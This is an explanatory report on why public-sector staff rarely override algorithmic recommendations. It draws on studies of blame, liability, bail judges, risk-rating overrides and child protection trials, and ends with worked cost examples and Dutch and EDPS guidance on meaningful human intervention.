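But the public may care less about the algorithm than judges think. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about a fictional judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9% more for following an algorithm's advice to grant probation than for deciding alone, and about 6% more than for deciding alone if the judge had rejected its advice to imprison the driver. Both effects were small, and a further survey found no significant difference.

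So agreeing with the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame in that experiment. Albright's explanation could still be right, because judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect it from newspapers or political opponents rather than the average voter. For Tom, his manager's opinion probably matters most.

### Defensive decisions

Public employees were making decisions to protect themselves from blame before they had algorithms to advise them. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another for self-protection. On average, the managers classed 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions of the past year as defensive. Such decisions were widespread at every level of the hierarchy.

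The managers were reporting on their own biggest decisions, and the survey didn't ask about algorithms. Caseworkers might make defensive decisions much less often in routine reviews, or more often if a temporary contract makes them more afraid of trouble. Still, a recommendation gives someone like Tom a ready-made defensive option. Doing nothing can also be defensive, and *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, includes officials who avoid making a useful decision because they fear a personal loss.

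The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) links the managers' defensive decisions to a poor error culture and a lack of open communication. An experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. It gave 315 managers scenarios that varied how safe people felt to speak up and how authentic their leader was. Defensive decisions increased when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety but made no further difference where people already felt safe. If this carries over to casework, two offices with the same algorithm and the same form could have quite different override rates because their managers differ.

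### Answering for results or for reasoning

Managers can judge an override by its result or by the caseworker's reasoning. Suppose Tom overrides ten recommendations after a proper check, each time with a 70% chance of being right. On average, three of his overrides will be wrong. A manager who looks only at results will see three mistakes, and Tom will soon learn to stop overriding at those odds. He won't learn this from a manager who looks at his reasoning and sees ten sensible decisions.

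Many psychologists prefer to hold people accountable for their reasoning because they worry that people who answer only for results become anxious, think less carefully and stick to bad choices. But people who answer for their reasoning may put their effort into writing a good defence, and an agency that never looks at results won't find out if its careful procedure produces bad decisions.

Telling staff that they are accountable may not be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes misled them. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Feeling accountable did seem to matter, but that finding came from a later analysis and may only mean that conscientious pilots are more careful. In other research, people checked a decision aid more closely after being warned that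 it made errors, but not after being reminded that they were responsible for the decision.

A line in the manual saying "the caseworker remains responsible" may therefore do little to make Tom check the file, and it could make him more afraid to override the recommendation.

### Doctors who reject AI advice

Researchers have studied blame for rejecting a machine's advice most directly in medicine. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to act as jurors in an invented case about a cancer patient in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a much higher one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

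Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States in 2023. They also ran it in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. These are the average ratings, grouped by the treatment that the patient received:

| Treatment and AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors |
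|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

For the same treatment, respondents rated a doctor who rejected the AI's advice as less reasonable than one who followed it, by 1.22 points in the 2020 survey and 0.42 in the 2023 survey, whether or not the dose was standard. Two surveys aren't enough to establish a downward trend. Among the 248 German doctors, the only clear effect was that giving a nonstandard dose lowered the rating.

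When Tom overrides the suspension, he is most like a doctor who gives the standard treatment against the AI's advice, because his agency's rules don't count a loan as income. If jurors' views are any guide, citing that rule would protect him better than writing that he disagreed with the score.

Jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something an AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed it and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Disagreeing with a correct AI therefore increased the blame on the radiologist much more than agreeing with a mistaken one reduced it.

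Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. If an agency published its algorithm's error rate, staff who override it might also be less likely to be blamed.

Blame also depended on how many times the radiologist had read the scan. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. About 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

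These experiments all concern patients who came to harm, so they don't show how often a doctor avoids a lawsuit by rejecting AI advice and preventing harm. Lawsuits against individual caseworkers over a single benefit decision are probably rare, so Tom has more reason to fear a disciplinary meeting than a jury.

### The moral crumple zone

Staff can also be blamed for accepting a recommendation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about legal risk if they departed from an AI's advice, but also about blame if they trusted it. When asked who would be at fault, one psychiatrist answered, "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor."

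*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame for systems they barely control. The term compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that started the accident. Elish sees a similar pattern in the response to an Uber self-driving car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against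 the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking.

The operators in these cases did make mistakes, and Elish doesn't deny it. But operators aren't always blamed. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

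Elish writes about accidents and public perceptions, not caseworkers or legal liability. Still, Tom could end up in the same position. The manual gives him the final decision, his name is on the suspension letter, and he had ten minutes for the case. Australia's aged care delegates have even less control, though no evidence has emerged that agencies have punished them for the algorithm's results.

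This seems to contradict Albright, whose explanation depends on some of the blame falling on the recommendation. The difference may depend on who backs the recommendation. Kentucky's legislature had put its advice into a public law, so a judge could cite it. An agency that describes its algorithm as mere "decision support" has a ready argument that any mistake was Tom's.

### Documented fears and inferred ones

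There is fairly good evidence that public service staff, such as Polish job counsellors and Allegheny call screeners, fear being blamed if they override an algorithm, but much less evidence that this fear is justified.

| Fear | Evidence that people have it | Evidence that it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble at work for overriding | Interviews in Poland and Allegheny County | Little; a lawsuit alleges it at naviHealth, a private company |
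| Public anger over a lenient override | Judges' behaviour before elections | The Milwaukee case, but surveys found little or no extra blame |
| Losing a lawsuit after rejecting AI advice | Interviews with doctors | Experiments with mock jurors |
| Taking the blame for a faulty tool | Interviews with doctors | Accidents in transport and nuclear power |

The last two fears are mostly inferences for caseworkers, but real cases are beginning to appear in public healthcare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The review doesn't specify whether the doctors had accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

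An agency can check its own record by sorting several years of complaints and disciplinary cases into wrong acceptances and wrong overrides, then comparing the number of warnings for each with the estimated number of mistakes. Suppose it gave 12 warnings for each kind of mistake, which looks fair, but reviewers estimate that staff made 40 wrong overrides and 400 wrong acceptances. A wrong override then led to a warning 30% of the time and a wrong acceptance only 3% of the time, so staff would be right to think that overriding is riskier. If the files contain no warnings, reviewers should ask staff what they have heard, because a story about one colleague who got into trouble years ago may be enough to stop them overriding.

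## How easy should overriding be?

Tom and his colleagues would probably override more often if they had less paperwork, more time and fairer treatment when they made mistakes. That would improve their agency's decisions only if enough of the extra overrides were right. In some of the most careful studies, people who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

### The case for discretion and the case for limits

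Dana's loan illustrates the usual argument for discretion, which is that staff often know something the data leave out. A tool can also predict a risk correctly and still recommend the wrong action, because the right decision may depend on more than that risk.

The argument for limiting overrides starts with fairness between claimants. If two people are in the same circumstances, one of them shouldn't lose her rent money because she got the stricter caseworker. Among bail judges in one American city, the strictest released just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient over 95%, even after researchers allowed for the shifts they worked. Some of that gap is chance, but a defendant's risk of staying in jail clearly depended on which judge was on duty. Australia's aged care department defended its algorithm on similar grounds.

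A fixed rule can also treat everyone alike and repeat the same mistake. If Tom's algorithm counts family loans as income, it will wrongly flag every claimant who has one. Tom overrides the flag for Dana, but a claimant with a less attentive caseworker still loses her money. Overrides can therefore reduce errors while making treatment less equal. Correcting the algorithm would help both claimants.

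### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Limits may also make decisions more accurate, if staff are worse than the algorithm at judging cases. This is hard to test for predictions, because nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Dana's case is fairly simple to check, because a reviewer can find out whether the £600 was a loan, whichever way Tom decided.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 1,000 defendants and a judge jails 120 of them. Nobody can tell from the court's records how many of the 120 would have caused trouble if released, so anywhere from none to all of the judge's overrides could have been good.

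Overrides can also change the outcome that the tool is predicting. Suppose a tool gives 100 offenders a 20% chance each of reoffending, but staff correctly put it at 40% and arrange closer supervision. If the supervision halves the risk, about 20 of them reoffend, as the tool predicted. The overrides would look like mistakes, although they stopped about 20 people from reoffending.

### Bail judges who override

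In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

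A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 out of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores.

Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time, which allowed the researchers to compare judges. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results came close to showing what would happen if all such defendants were released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than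 the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the tool at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97%.

The defendants judges jailed may even have been safer than those they released. About 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were arrested again, but the researchers estimated that only 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of about 9% among those they jailed, though this estimate is very rough and the true rate could be as high as 20%.

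The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar scores, so they probably made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. They also released fewer people for several shifts after an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

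Letting only the good judges override would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Experience didn't predict who they were either. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were less likely to be in the better group.

These judges had less chance than Tom to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes. The law also gave them a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. The study is strong evidence against easy overrides in quick decisions like these, but weaker evidence against them when a caseworker has talked to the claimant.

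Pushing judges to comply would not necessarily reduce misconduct. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges followed more recommendations to detain before elections, but misconduct barely changed. The judges were jailing more people, whereas the comparison with the tool kept the number of people in jail the same and changed only which people were jailed.

### Sentencing in Virginia

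Judges have several aims when sentencing, including punishment and mercy, so a prediction of reoffending can't settle whether they were right to depart from a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores for some people convicted of felonies. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences, and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

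Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who often had high scores because young people reoffend more. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think they deserve less blame than a 40-year-old. The lighter sentence is a mistake if judged only by reoffending, but there is a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency, and by that standard the judge is using the override as intended.

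But Virginia had explicitly said that the scores were supposed to lower the prison population, according to Harvard's *HDSI’s 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), which summarises a talk by Stevenson. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable reduction in incarceration and no gain in public safety. They attribute this to judges using their discretion to depart from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other aims. If a legislature adopts a tool for one aim and judges pursue another, somebody has to decide whose aim should take priority, because better data won't settle the question.

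### When staff change offenders' risk ratings

Prison and probation staff in many places can raise or lower an offender's risk rating. Researchers have mostly found that the changed ratings don't predict reoffending better than the originals. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied records on 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff changed the rating in 15.4% of cases, and the changed ratings were generally worse at predicting reoffending.

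McCafferty, in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found the same among young offenders in Ohio. Cohen and colleagues, in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, found that overrides did not improve prediction in the US federal system. They point out that an override isn't pure professional judgement, because staff start from the score. Decades of research showing that formulas beat unaided judgement therefore don't settle whether overrides improve prediction, although these results also suggest that they don't.

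Supervision makes these studies harder to interpret because it may have prevented some of the offences that staff foresaw. Closer supervision can also reveal offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make the overrides look better than they were. Staff also sometimes raise a rating because of how terrible a new crime would be, not how likely they think it is.

The direction of the changes is harder to excuse, since 94.1% of overrides in Ontario raised the rating. If staff were mainly correcting errors, we would expect them to lower many more ratings, unless the tool nearly always rated too low. Staff seem more likely to have been acting out of caution, which fits the earlier evidence that people fear blame for leniency more than for harshness.

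### Child protection, where staff were free to ignore the score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a Colorado county where staff could ignore an algorithm's risk score without filling in a form or facing a penalty. In the experiment reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children to two groups over 17 months. Teams of about five people decided which reports to investigate, and they could see the score, which ran from 1 to 20, for children in only one of the groups.

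Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit showed a statistically significant but small improvement of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

Staff achieved this without investigating more children overall or more of those with high scores. The score came mostly from a family's past records and left out the new allegation, so it could be low for a child in immediate danger or high for a child who was the subject of a trivial complaint. Officials had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. A high risk doesn't always mean that an investigation will help, and staff seem to have judged fairly well when it would.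 Their discussion notes suggest that seeing the score made them think more about what had changed in the family.

Grimon and Mills then asked whether the county should have forced staff to investigate every child with a high score. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff chose not to investigate, later hospital records were almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average when staff worked without the tool, but only about 0.1 worse when they had it. Staff with the tool were already finding most of the children in danger, so compulsory investigations would have added a lot of work for little benefit. They also estimated that leaving the choice to the algorithm would have widened the gaps in investigation rates for Hispanic and low-income children.

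Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a similar tool and made nearly the opposite recommendation. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, they examined about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States. The software could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which gave them a comparison group. They found that the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, had little effect on high-risk ones and lost influence over time. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-risk reports by default, with the team able to override if it gives its reasons.

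That would make overriding harder, based on weaker evidence than the Colorado trial provides. The timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers couldn't tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period before the launch and couldn't properly check whether the two had always differed. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, so the finding that the score reduced investigations depends on statistical adjustments. Vaithianathan also led the development of this family of tools.

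The study's argument that the tool would outperform staff has another weakness. The study tests how well staff decisions and scores predicted a child's removal from home. But staff were deciding whether a new allegation justified an investigation, and the score was not based on that allegation. If a team correctly declined to investigate a trivial complaint about a high-risk family, and a court removed the child a year later for some other reason, the team's decision would count as a poor prediction.

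A third county saw benefits when staff did move towards the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the highest-risk children, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors kept their discretion, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The two trials show that a tool can help while overriding remains easy. They do not show that stricter rules would have done worse, because neither trial included a group of staff who had to follow the score.

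### Why the accuracy of overrides is a poor guide

An agency may be wrong to respond to this evidence by allowing only overrides that are very likely to be right. Suppose Tom's agency has a strict rule under which staff make 100 overrides a year, and 70 are right. The 70 right overrides each remove an error and the 30 wrong ones each add one, so the agency ends up with 40 fewer errors than it would have with no overrides.

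It then shortens the form and drops supervisor approval. Staff now make 300 overrides, of which 180 are right and 120 wrong:

| | Strict rule | Easier rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 70 | 180 | 110 |
| Wrong overrides | 30 | 120 | 90 |
| Share that are right | 70% | 60% | 55% of the extra overrides |
| Net errors removed | 40 | 60 | 20 |

A manager who looked only at the accuracy of overrides would see it fall from 70% to 60% and bring back the strict rule. The agency would then make 20 more errors a year. Accuracy fell because staff usually bring their most obvious cases first, whatever the rule, so the extra overrides were in less obvious cases. A better test is whether those 200 extra overrides did more good than harm. They did slightly more good, since 55% were right, which means they corrected 110 errors and introduced 90.

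If each override adds 25 minutes of work, the extra 200 overrides also took about 83 hours, or just over four hours for each error removed. That may be worthwhile to prevent a wrongful suspension, but not to prevent a letter from going out a day late.

### When one error does more harm than another

The calculation so far counts every error equally. Suppose instead that a wrong override does twice as much harm as a right one prevents. The strict rule's 30 wrong overrides then count as 60 against its 70 right ones, a net gain of 10. The easier rule's 120 wrong overrides count as 240 against its 180 right ones, a net loss of 60. The easier rule was the better choice when errors counted equally, but it is now worse than allowing no overrides.

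| Harm from a wrong override, compared with the harm a right one prevents | Gain under the strict rule | Gain under the easier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 55 | 120 |
| The same | 40 | 60 |
| One and a half times | 25 | 0 |
| Twice | 10 | −60 |
| Three times | −20 | −180 |

The two rules are equally good when a wrong override does about 1.2 times as much harm as following a wrong recommendation. Above roughly 2.3 times, even the strict rule does more harm than good. An agency therefore can't choose between them until it has decided roughly how bad each kind of error is.

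That judgement also determines how sure Tom should be. If h is the harm from a wrong override divided by the harm that a right one prevents, he should override when the chance that he is right is more than

h ÷ (1 + h)

leaving aside the time it takes. That means 33% if a wrong override does half as much harm, 50% if the harms are equal and 67% if it does twice as much.

Staff may not use those thresholds, because they may give too little or too much weight to the harm of a wrong override. A little paperwork may improve their decisions if they override on a whim, but it will mostly stop good overrides if they already worry about getting it wrong.

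### Criteria for setting the override cost

The tool's accuracy matters because even good staff can make more wrong overrides than right ones when a tool is rarely wrong. Suppose staff override 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If the tool is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, they make 160 right overrides and 80 wrong ones. If it is wrong in only 20, the same staff make 16 right overrides and 98 wrong ones. The agency should measure accuracy separately for different kinds of case, because a tool that works well on average may be inaccurate for claimants with irregular shifts.

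Probably the best reason for making overrides easy is that staff may know things the tool doesn't. The Colorado teams knew about the new allegation and Tom knew about Dana's phone call, whereas the bail judges had little beyond a report. An agency could ask for a one-line explanation when staff can name a fact that the tool lacks, and a longer one when they only disagree with how it weighs the facts it has. Some staff will learn to name a fact every time, so reviewers would need to check a sample.

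*The harm of each error* should include harm to people who never complain. Dana could lose her home if her payments are wrongly suspended, while wrongly paying her for another month costs the agency a few hundred pounds. Agencies can usually count their own losses more easily than the claimant's, so they may make lenient overrides too difficult.

An override needs less checking beforehand if the agency can reverse a mistake. Agencies can often recover an overpayment, although doing so can cause hardship, but nobody can give a defendant back three weeks spent in jail. For a reversible decision, the agency could let an override take effect immediately and review it a month later, which protects the claimant and keeps the check.

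The same tool may need to be easy to override in one direction and harder in the other. In bail and offender supervision, where staff tend to err towards harshness, it makes sense to scrutinise harsher overrides more closely than lenient ones. In child protection, an agency may reasonably make it harder for staff to leave a high-scoring child without a visit, as Allegheny County does.

Applied to decisions like those above, the criteria might give these results:

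| Override | Main consideration | Reasonable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying Dana when the tool recommends suspension | Tom knows about the loan, and the agency can review the payment later | One line citing the phone note |
| Suspend Dana when the tool recommends paying | She could lose her home before anyone corrects a mistake | Written reasons and a second caseworker's view |
| Investigate a low-scoring family after a serious new allegation | The tool ignores the allegation, and missing abuse could be disastrous | One click |
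| Jail a defendant whom the tool recommends releasing | Time in jail is irreversible, and nobody can later prove the decision wrong | Written reasons naming a fact the tool lacks |

The effort required to override a recommendation should change when the tool does. If Tom's agency adds a field for family loans, he will have less information that the algorithm lacks, and a claimant's loan will no longer be a good reason to make overriding easy.

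## Changing the procedure and testing the change

Once an agency knows which burden deters its staff from overriding, it can look for a remedy, but it will find more advice than evidence of what works. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) point to a "dearth of research and guidance" on what human oversight should look like in practice. They wrote about US benefits systems for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and its partner, the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub.

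Two European regulators also published advice that year. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in September.

| What deters staff | Remedy | How far it has got |
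|---|---|---|
| Reasons required only for overrides | Reasons for both choices | In use in US federal courts, effect unknown |
| Reasons required only for overrides | Reasons for a random sample | Proposal |
| Too little time | Protected time and smaller caseloads | Experiments with deadlines |
| A manager who may refuse | Approval by a colleague or panel | Teams decide cases in child protection, effect unknown |
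| Targets for agreement | No such targets | Home Office policy, effect unknown |
| Seeing the recommendation first | Recording one's own judgement first | Experiments, and some radiology work |
| Hearing only about mistakes | Feedback on all past decisions | Partly tried in Allegheny County |
| Fear of blame | Protection for overrides made in good faith | Proposal, with a related experiment |

### Reasons and recorded disagreement

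US federal judges already give reasons for every sentence, but because they all work under the same rule, their record can't show how much the rule affects their decisions. The antibiotic trial suggests that asking staff for reasons whether they accept or override a recommendation would make the pressure more even, though busy staff may paste in a stock explanation.

Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested a cheaper option, letting staff record that they disagree with the algorithm, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of their comments, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Tom could accept the suspension and tick a box marked "I disagree", and the agency would find out how many overrides its procedure deters. But Dana would still lose her payment, and the file would now show that Tom knew the suspension was wrong. The tick should therefore send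 the case to someone with the time and authority to change the result. Another respondent asked for something similar, a written escalation process for staff who have doubts.

### Time and targets

Setting aside an hour a day for checking would not work in Tom's busy office. It would leave him 360 minutes for 40 cases, which take 400 minutes even if he accepts every recommendation.

The caseload has to fall too. At 35 cases a day, Tom could override up to 8% of recommendations instead of 2%. But his team of eight would handle 280 cases a day instead of 320, so the backlog would grow by 40 cases a day unless the agency added slightly more than one caseworker. The experiments with deadlines support giving staff more time, though only for single decisions.

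Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff numbers to rise with caseloads. They also suggest that an agency consider presuming in the claimant's favour if it can't review cases in time. Dana would then keep her benefit until someone had time to review her case. The presumption would probably increase overpayments, but it would also give the agency a reason to hire the extra caseworker.

Removing targets for agreement costs nothing, though an agency's other targets may also deter overrides. The Home Office says it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, but the effect of not having them is unknown. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without reviewing them properly, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) attributes partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better,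 since staff could reach it by rejecting correct recommendations.

### A colleague's opinion

Staff may find it easier to ask a colleague for approval than to ask a manager. The Colorado child protection trial can't show whether a team does better than one caseworker, because teams made the decisions in both groups.

The EDPS describes two ways to involve a second person. A colleague can review the first person's decision, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answers. Separate judgements make it harder for one person to copy the other, but they take more time.

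It also matters what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each catches 30% of wrong recommendations, independently of the other. They will stop only 9% of the errors if both have to object before the agency overrides, but will flag 51% if one objection triggers a closer look. In practice, two people looking at the same misleading screen will often miss the same errors, which would move both figures towards 30%.

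Requiring a second person to agree to an override, but not to an acceptance, can therefore lower the catch rate even if every colleague is friendly and quick. Tom's agency could instead ask for a second opinion on every recommendation to suspend. At 10 minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take 167 hours a year.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Tom could also write down his own decision before the screen shows him the recommendation. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", and the evidence for it is better than for most other remedies. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice influenced people less if they saw it after making their own judgement. The EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way.

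Making their own estimate before seeing the recommendation doesn't protect people completely. The pathologists in the time-pressure experiment did this, and wrong advice still led them to change some correct estimates. Someone who has committed to an answer may also stick to it when the recommendation is better.

If the extra step adds three minutes to each case, Tom needs two more hours a day, but he has only 20 minutes to spare. Doing it in two randomly chosen cases a day would take six minutes. This wouldn't protect the other claimants, but the agency would find out how often Tom gives up his own view after seeing the recommendation. The override rate can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish cases where he changed his mind from cases where he agreed from the start.

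### Feedback and protection from blame

Staff should be told whether they were right or wrong, both when they override a recommendation and when they accept one. Allegheny County's replies to staff, by contrast, often just defended the score. If a letter from Dana's sister confirms the loan, for example, someone should tell Tom that he was right. Such feedback works for facts that the agency can check later, but much less well for predictions.

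The EDPS recommends learning from Threat Image Projection, an airport security method in which software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. Caseworkers could get similar feedback, in private, from a few closed cases a month.

Protection from blame is harder to define. The Dutch draft advises organisations not to punish staff for mistakes, but adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences. An agency could reconcile the two by protecting anyone who checked the file, recorded an honest reason and had no personal interest in the result. The scenario experiment on defensive decisions offers some support for this, but didn't test a written promise of protection.

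Such a promise would also have to cover managers, because reassurance in the manual does little for a counsellor whose manager is afraid of the ministry. In Poland's pilot, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles, "because the Ministry will check it", as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

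### What the regulators advise

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help for organisations. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version calls for manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and monitoring that includes override rates. The EDPS states that its own advice is not a legal interpretation.

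When assessing authority, both regulators consider more than formal permission. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing the system. The draft also advises giving staff room to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out and, if necessary, to contact the person concerned. Without that room, the decision could still count as solely automated.

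The EDPS suggests that if staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is acting on its own and set up oversight accordingly. For VioGén, where police accept 95% of ratings, the ministry would then have to show that officers actually check the ratings. That seems fair, since only the ministry has the files.

Neither regulator sets a minimum time for a review. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. The Dutch draft advises organisations to ask how many decisions staff must make each day and to go through the process with them several times, using synthetic data if necessary. A fixed minimum would not suit every decision, but without one an agency can claim that almost any review is long enough. An agency could at least publish its own time standard for each type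 of decision and the share of cases that meet it.

The Dutch draft's section on screen design warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none, and that people tend to hold on to whatever they see first. It recommends explaining what a score means and considering whether staff can correct or add data on the same screen. For Dana's review, the phone note could appear beside the £600 entry, above the score.

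Staff may also assume that everyone on a list of flagged people did something to get there. To prevent this, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list whom the algorithm didn't flag. An agency would have to limit its review of these people to reading their files, because contacting them or investigating further could cause them stress for no reason.

Agencies need to test explanations before relying on them. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose the right treatment less often when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Showing "unexplained income of £600" on Tom's screen might similarly make the suspension more convincing even if it were wrong.

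The Dutch draft also recommends tracking how often staff reject recommendations, but warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question the algorithm. An agency that follows this advice should tell staff why it is keeping count.

In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the country's tax administration, the Belastingdienst, to draw up a plan by 1 December for checking its automated selection tools against the law. According to the Belastingdienst's response, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful human intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to prove that it did. An agency therefore needs records of its reviews as well as a good procedure.

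### Advice for US benefits agencies

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban drew on existing research and a workshop with officials, advocates, legal and technical experts, and people who receive benefits. They want agencies to specify how far staff may change an algorithm's recommendation. For example, a caseworker who disagrees with the recommended hours of home care might be allowed to set a new number, or only to adjust the recommendation by a certain margin.

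They also want managers to look for patterns instead of leaving staff to correct the same error repeatedly. If an algorithm regularly gives too little home care to people with cerebral palsy, someone with the authority to fix it should do so. If the override rate suddenly drops, senior staff should find out why. This is good advice, because a drop could mean that the algorithm has improved or that a new manager has started refusing requests.

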